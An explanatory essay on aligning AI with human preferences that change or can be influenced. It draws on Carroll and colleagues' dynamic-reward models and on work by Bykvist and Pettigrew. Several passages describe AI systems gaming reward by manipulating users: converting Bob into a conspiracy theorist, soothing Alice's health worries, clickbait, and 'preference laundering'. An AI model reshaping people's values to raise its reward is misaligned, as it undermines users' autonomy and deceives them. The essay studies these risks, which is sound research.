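The shopper who has just eaten ordered salad for Tuesday only because she expected to enjoy it more than stew. If she learns how much she will want stew that day, and believes it, she will probably buy the stew instead.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a different kind of case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A better forecast would not have changed her first instruction, because she already expected to want fast food when she gave it.

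The difference is whether a person wants something only if she will still want it when the time comes, a distinction that Bykvist (2007) uses in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. The shopper wants salad on Tuesday only if she will still like the idea on Tuesday. Bykvist says that he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. Alice's wish, like Bykvist's, does not depend on her still having it later.

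When a desire is conditional in this way, correcting the forecast usually settles what a system should do. A shopper who knows the facts will choose the same dinner for Tuesday whether they shop hungry or full. But Alice can disagree with her earlier self after her preferences change, even if she knew all the same facts before.

Appetites can also raise the harder problem. In the Amsterdam study, people who were hungry both when they ordered and when they took their snacks still took more junk food than they had ordered. A system that predicted perfectly what they would take would have had to decide whether to deliver that or what they had ordered.

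### A model in which the rewards change

Carroll and colleagues use a dynamic-reward Markov decision process to describe cases like Alice's. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It lists the possible situations and actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and the reward for each step.

The dynamic-reward version adds a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state. This covers anything that affects how she evaluates events, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. When the system takes action a in situation x, the probability of what comes next is

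T(x′,θ′ | x,θ,a)

so the action can change the person as well as her situation. Each θ also has its own reward function, r(x,a,x′ | θ), which can score any step, including steps that happen while the person has a different θ. Alice's original reward function gives a low score to a burger she eats next year, however much she wants it by then.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back. His two reward functions are:

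| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's natural preferences | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

A system that serves a person's natural preferences should never show him conspiracy theories, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist. If it instead serves the preferences he has as a conspiracy theorist, it should always show them, even if he has lost interest.

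### Serving the first Bob, the last Bob or each in turn

Suppose Bob starts with his natural preferences and the system runs for ten steps. The system might score its plans by his initial preferences, his preferences at each step (real-time reward), or his final preferences (final reward).

| Plans scored by | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 100 | −1,000 |
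| Real-time preferences | 100 | 800 |
| Final preferences | 100 | 1,000 |

With real-time scoring, the first exposure scores −100 because Bob still hates it. Each of the other nine scores 100, for a total of 800. The system therefore gains by changing him, much as the traveller who scored plans by its later weights gained by taking a thirst pill. Changing him scores higher than doing nothing only if the system runs for at least three steps. Over two steps, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20.

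Under final scoring, even the initial loss disappears, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at 100, so influencing him raises the score within a single step.

Serving Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want, but only because he didn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he somehow recovers, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because if he is still a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more of the same.

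Under initial scoring, Alice's assistant refuses fast food for good, even if she recovers and changes her mind after careful thought. Real-time or final scoring can lead it to do something she never asked for. In the paper's version of the story, an assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

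Existing training methods resemble these rules. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning add up clicks as they happen, which is close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Learning a reward model once and then training on it for a long time is closer to initial reward.

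### Eight objectives and their failures

The paper compares these three objectives with five others:

| Objective | How it scores a plan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Rewards the system for making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By her preferences at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to how she changed |
| Initial reward | By her preferences at the start | Can lock her in, or leave her permanently unhappy |
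| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still push her away from it |
| Constrained real-time reward | By her preferences at each step, but the system must leave their natural course unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | By her preferences now, looking one step ahead | Misses later costs and can still influence her |
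| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | By every set of preferences she could come to have, none of which may rate it below inaction | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) first discards any plan that at least one version of the person would rate below the system doing nothing. It then picks a plan from the rest such that no other remaining plan is better for one version without being worse for another.

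An example based on a story by Derek Parfit shows how a system can influence a person's preferences even if it ignores their future ones. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which leaves him 10 units worse off per step by his new preferences. The system has no incentive to change his preferences, but life as a poet changes them anyway. Natural shifts reward fails in the same way, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

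Looking only one step ahead removes the incentive to convert Bob, but it also ignores later harm. Suppose a news service can offer clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes readers lose faith in the service. A myopic system chooses the clickbait because the loss of trust falls outside its horizon. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this. A longer horizon lets a system account for such harm, but it also gives the system time to benefit from changing people.

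The authors judged the behaviour each objective would produce in five examples. Apart from privileged reward, whose results depend on the set chosen, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never led to anything they marked as undesirable. A system following constrained real-time reward does nothing in all five examples, and one following ParetoUD does nothing in four. In the fifth, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. The ParetoUD system makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. The authors found this example hard to assess.

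For Alice, ParetoUD rules out ordering the burger, because that is worse than inaction under her original preferences. It also rules out pestering her to eat vegetables if that is worse than inaction under her later preferences. So the assistant does nothing, which to Alice that evening is a refusal. This gives her original self what she asked for, even though inaction looks neutral in the mathematics.

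### Why a fuller description of the state doesn't help

Letting a value estimate depend on hunger solved the packing problem, so a designer might try to solve this one by adding θ to the system's description of the state. The result would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single reward function, r(x,θ,a,x′,θ′).

When Bob first sees a conspiracy theory, he has his natural preferences before the step and a conspiracy theorist's preferences after it. One set gives the step a reward of −100, and the other gives it 100. The description now includes both sets, but the designer still has to choose which one determines the reward. If the designer uses the preferences Bob has at the start of each step, the result is real-time reward, and the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

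Hunger was easier because the shopper accepts at lunchtime that her hunger at dinner will determine how good the dinner is. She would put the same number in the table at either time. For this sort of reason, Carroll and colleagues think that a change in appetite should generally not count as a change of reward, though they add that existing methods for learning rewards tend to mix up appetites, beliefs and values.

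More precise numbers wouldn't settle the matter either. In another of the paper's examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she rates nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Bob's example has the same numbers, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. No rule based only on the rewards and how they change can treat the two cases differently.

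### Do abandoned wishes count?

In Parfit's own version of the poet story, he most wanted to be a poet when he was young, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes Parfit's question of whether the old desire gives him any reason to write poems now.

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. On that view, Alice's assistant should order the burger if she has really stopped caring about her health.

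It is hard to say what a person "really" wants when their preferences change. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion but is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. If past values don't count, it seems that Bill should call one. Brandt replied that Bill's new desire isn't "ideal" and can be ignored, but Pettigrew points out that this leaves Bill with no basis for deciding, since Brandt has already ruled out his old values.

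Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed. Fear has broken the usual link between what he values and what he does, which is how Pettigrew understands temptation. Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who is so moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a visit to Rome that she converts. On the way home a car accident leaves her dying, and she asks for a priest. Few people would say she should stick to her old atheism.

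So if Alice craves a burger after a bad day, the assistant can refuse based on what she values now, without giving any weight to what she valued in the past. If she makes the same request after thinking it over and deciding that she would rather enjoy her food than live as long as possible, Brandt's argument favours ordering the burger.

### How a life feels to the person leading it

In *Prudence for changing selves*, Bykvist (2006) considers choices that determine what the chooser will prefer. For example, you might wish you were single if you marry, and wish you were married if you don't. Bykvist argues that how you feel about a life while you are leading it is what counts, and that how you would have felt about a life you never lead is irrelevant.

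This has a surprising consequence for Alice. The following numbers are from a case in Bykvist's later paper, and they fit her if one life is healthy and the other is full of fast food. A positive number means that she favours a life, and a negative number means that she disfavours it.

| | Her rating of the healthy life | Her rating of the fast-food life |
|---|---|---|
| While living healthily | 0 | −2 |
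| While living on fast food | 8 | 6 |

Alice prefers the healthy life to the fast-food life, whichever one she leads. But she is indifferent to the healthy life while leading it, and she favours the fast-food life while leading that one, so on Bykvist's account she can't be better off living healthily. He accepts the general conclusion that a person's preferences between two lives don't determine which is better for her.

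An assistant that followed this account might soothe Alice's worries, since her satisfaction while eating fast food is what counts. Bykvist can partly defend the account, because his model considers only preferences that pass whatever test a theory of well-being sets, such as being rational, autonomous and authentic. Contentment that a machine has talked her into might fail that test. But then the verdict on soothing her would depend mostly on the test. The model also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, so it doesn't cover cases where Alice changes her mind partway through.

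### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew treats a person as something like a group of her past, present and future selves. When one self has to decide, it should use a weighted average of how much all the selves value each outcome. Suppose Alice's original self prefers a refusal by 8 units, while her present self prefers the burger by 4. If we ignore her future selves, the assistant should refuse if the original self gets more than a third of the weight.

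The answer depends entirely on the weights. Pettigrew thinks that rationality puts few limits on them, but he offers other reasons for setting them one way or another. One is that a person who has justly benefited from certain sorts of sacrifice by her past selves owes their preferences some weight. His example is Blandine, who for years gave up time with her friends to practise music and to study, so that she could support herself as a musician. Then her values change, and she wants to study particle physics instead. Her schoolwork helped her win a university place, so she has benefited from the efforts of past selves who wanted something else.

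If Alice kept to a miserable diet for a year and now enjoys the resulting good health, the assistant has a reason to hesitate over the burger. It has no such reason if she gave the instruction yesterday and has sacrificed nothing. The principle doesn't determine how much weight a year of dieting should get.

Pettigrew also suggests giving more weight to selves that are closely connected to the present one, for instance by shared values. This is plausible for changes that happen by themselves, but it works badly when a system causes the change, because the more an assistant altered Alice's values, the less weight her original objection would get.

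Averaging also requires the selves to use the same scale, so that 8 units for one Alice is twice 4 units for another. If a system learned these numbers by asking, each self would have a motive to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues point out this problem in Bob's case. Over ten steps, his natural self could protect itself from conversion by reporting a penalty of more than 800 instead of 100. His converted self could then inflate its own rewards, and the two could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

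### Waiting, and asking again

A system can often act sensibly without settling any of this if it can find out which kind of case it faces, and waiting can help it do so. If Alice still wants the burger policy changed next week, after several meals and some sleep, a passing craving is a less likely explanation.

Delay can also undo some of the mistakes that projection bias causes. With a cooling-off period, a buyer who pays too much for a convertible on a sunny day can cancel on the next dull one. But if the car is worth more to her than its price, the same dull day may lead her to cancel a good purchase. A cooling-off period therefore helps most when people tend to buy in an unusual state and reconsider in a more typical one. It doesn't help if the buyer's state stays the same until the period ends, as when a healthy person chooses insurance against a long illness.

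An assistant learns more by asking a person in several states than by waiting. Suppose it asks Alice about fast food at breakfast, before dinner and after dinner for a month. If she says no every morning and yes every evening, her wants follow a stable pattern, and she can use the record to decide what to do about it. If she says no at all hours until the tenth and yes at all hours afterwards, something other than her daily appetite has changed. By asking repeatedly, the assistant can distinguish an appetite from a lasting change, but it can't tell from her answers whether the change was good or whether it caused the change itself.

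### Binding instructions

Alice's original instruction was an attempt to bind her later self. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, explains why a rational person might want to do this. In his example, at one o'clock he would like to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather not log on at all than spend thirty minutes there, but he knows that after five minutes he will want to stay for thirty. Without a way to bind himself, his best choice is to stay off altogether. But if he can install an app that cuts him off after five minutes, he gets what he wanted, minus the small cost of the app.

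Binding is attractive here because the change is brief and he expects to regret giving in. It is harder to defend when the later preference will last. In an example from Pettigrew's earlier book, Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities once he retires. He likes the idea, but the decision is irreversible, and he knows that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children. If he accepts, he will live for years with a choice he no longer agrees with.

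This suggests that an assistant should let people change their advance instructions, but only after a delay. Alice could set a rule that she can cancel at any time, with the cancellation taking effect three days later. A craving would usually pass by then, and if she had really changed her mind, she would only have to wait a short time. She would have to choose the delay herself, in advance, because any delay seems too long during a craving.

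People seem to want both kinds of control. In a survey reported in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents were fairly positive about setting their preferences in advance and about changing an AI system's results afterwards. The survey doesn't cover instructions that users can't easily override, so it provides little evidence of how Alice would feel when the assistant refused.

### Limits on influence

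Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose another approach in *Constructive Alignment*, which is to limit how far a system may change people, whatever its goal. They object that ParetoUD is too conservative, because inaction always passes its test and would often be the only option it recommends. They also think influence is unavoidable, since any system people use for long will affect what they want.

One proposal would compare a person's expected preferences at each time with those she would have under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap at any one time must stay within a limit, and so must the sum of the gaps over time.

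Suppose Alice's concern for her health is 8 out of 10 and would stay there without the assistant. With the assistant, it drops to 6 on the first day and stays at 6 for 30 days. The daily gap is 2, so the total gap is 60. If her concern instead fell steadily from 8 to 6 over the 30 days, the total would be about 30.

Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum gap to limit how fast preferences change, but their definition doesn't do this, since a maximum of 2 permits both the sudden drop and the gradual one. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the gap can grow from one day to the next. The budget's drawback is that it counts a change again every day the change lasts, so an assistant that taught Alice to enjoy vegetables would soon use it up.

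The measure compares expected preferences, so opposite influences can also cancel out. If an assistant were equally likely to raise or lower Alice's concern by 2, her expected concern would be unchanged and the measured gap would be zero.

Limits on the size of a system's influence don't distinguish good influence from bad, so Kanwal and Tran add other conditions. One is that the system shouldn't increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. An assistant that soothes Alice by playing down the risks of her diet breaks this rule, and nobody has to decide which Alice is right to see that. The rule doesn't help if the assistant soothes her without saying anything false or misleading. Another condition is that the person should endorse how things went when she looks back at the end, which by itself has the same flaw as final reward. They present all this as a framework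 and leave others to work out the limits, the measures and the baseline.

There is less direct evidence on whether AI systems shift lasting preferences than these proposals might suggest. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing what people saw in their feeds changed the emotions they expressed. This shows influence on what people posted during the experiment, but it doesn't show that their values changed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves users towards wants that suit its owner and then appears only to serve them. The paper presents this as a risk rather than something researchers have measured. To measure it, a company could randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant and compare what they want a year later,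 including on matters unrelated to the assistant.

### Is refusing Alice paternalistic?

An assistant that refuses to order Alice's dinner seems to be treating an adult as unfit to run her own life. The obvious reply is that the assistant is only following her orders, since Alice herself decided that she should eat well.

That reply assumes that the Alice who gave the order has authority over the Alice who wants to cancel it. Pettigrew notes that many theorists think taking away a person's options reduces her autonomy, especially options she would have chosen. Binding Alice reduces her autonomy if autonomy belongs to each self, but she may be exercising it by binding herself if it belongs to the whole person. He doesn't offer a solution.

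Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who defend nudges that steer people's choices without removing options, hold that a nudge is acceptable if the people it affects would approve of it by their own judgement. Pettigrew describes how this test can go wrong. A government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child, though he is set against it. He comes to love the child, and when he learns what the government did, he is glad of it. The nudge passes the test because it created the preferences he now uses to judge it.

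Requiring approval both before and after would rule out the government's campaign and soothing Alice, but it would also rule out some welcome interference. Kanwal and Tran point out that leaving people alone is a poor standard when addiction has already shaped what they want, and that intervening may then protect their ability to choose. A smoker who doesn't want help today might be grateful for it in a year. But Bob is also grateful after his conversion, so later gratitude alone can't show that an intervention was justified.

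For an assistant, the kind of interference matters more. When Alice's assistant declines to order a burger, it can tell her why, remind her of her instruction and explain how to cancel it. She can also walk to the restaurant, so the refusal leaves her options and values almost unchanged. If the assistant instead works on her feelings until she stops worrying, she may never learn that it did so, and she no longer has the values that would have made her object. An assistant can therefore have fairly wide permission to carry out instructions like Alice's and very little permission to change what she cares about, even if nobody can say which of her preferences is the right one. The case for refusing gets weaker as the assistant controls more of her life. If it does all her shopping and holds her bank card, its refusal leaves her unable to get a burger, and she needs a quicker way to overrule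 it.
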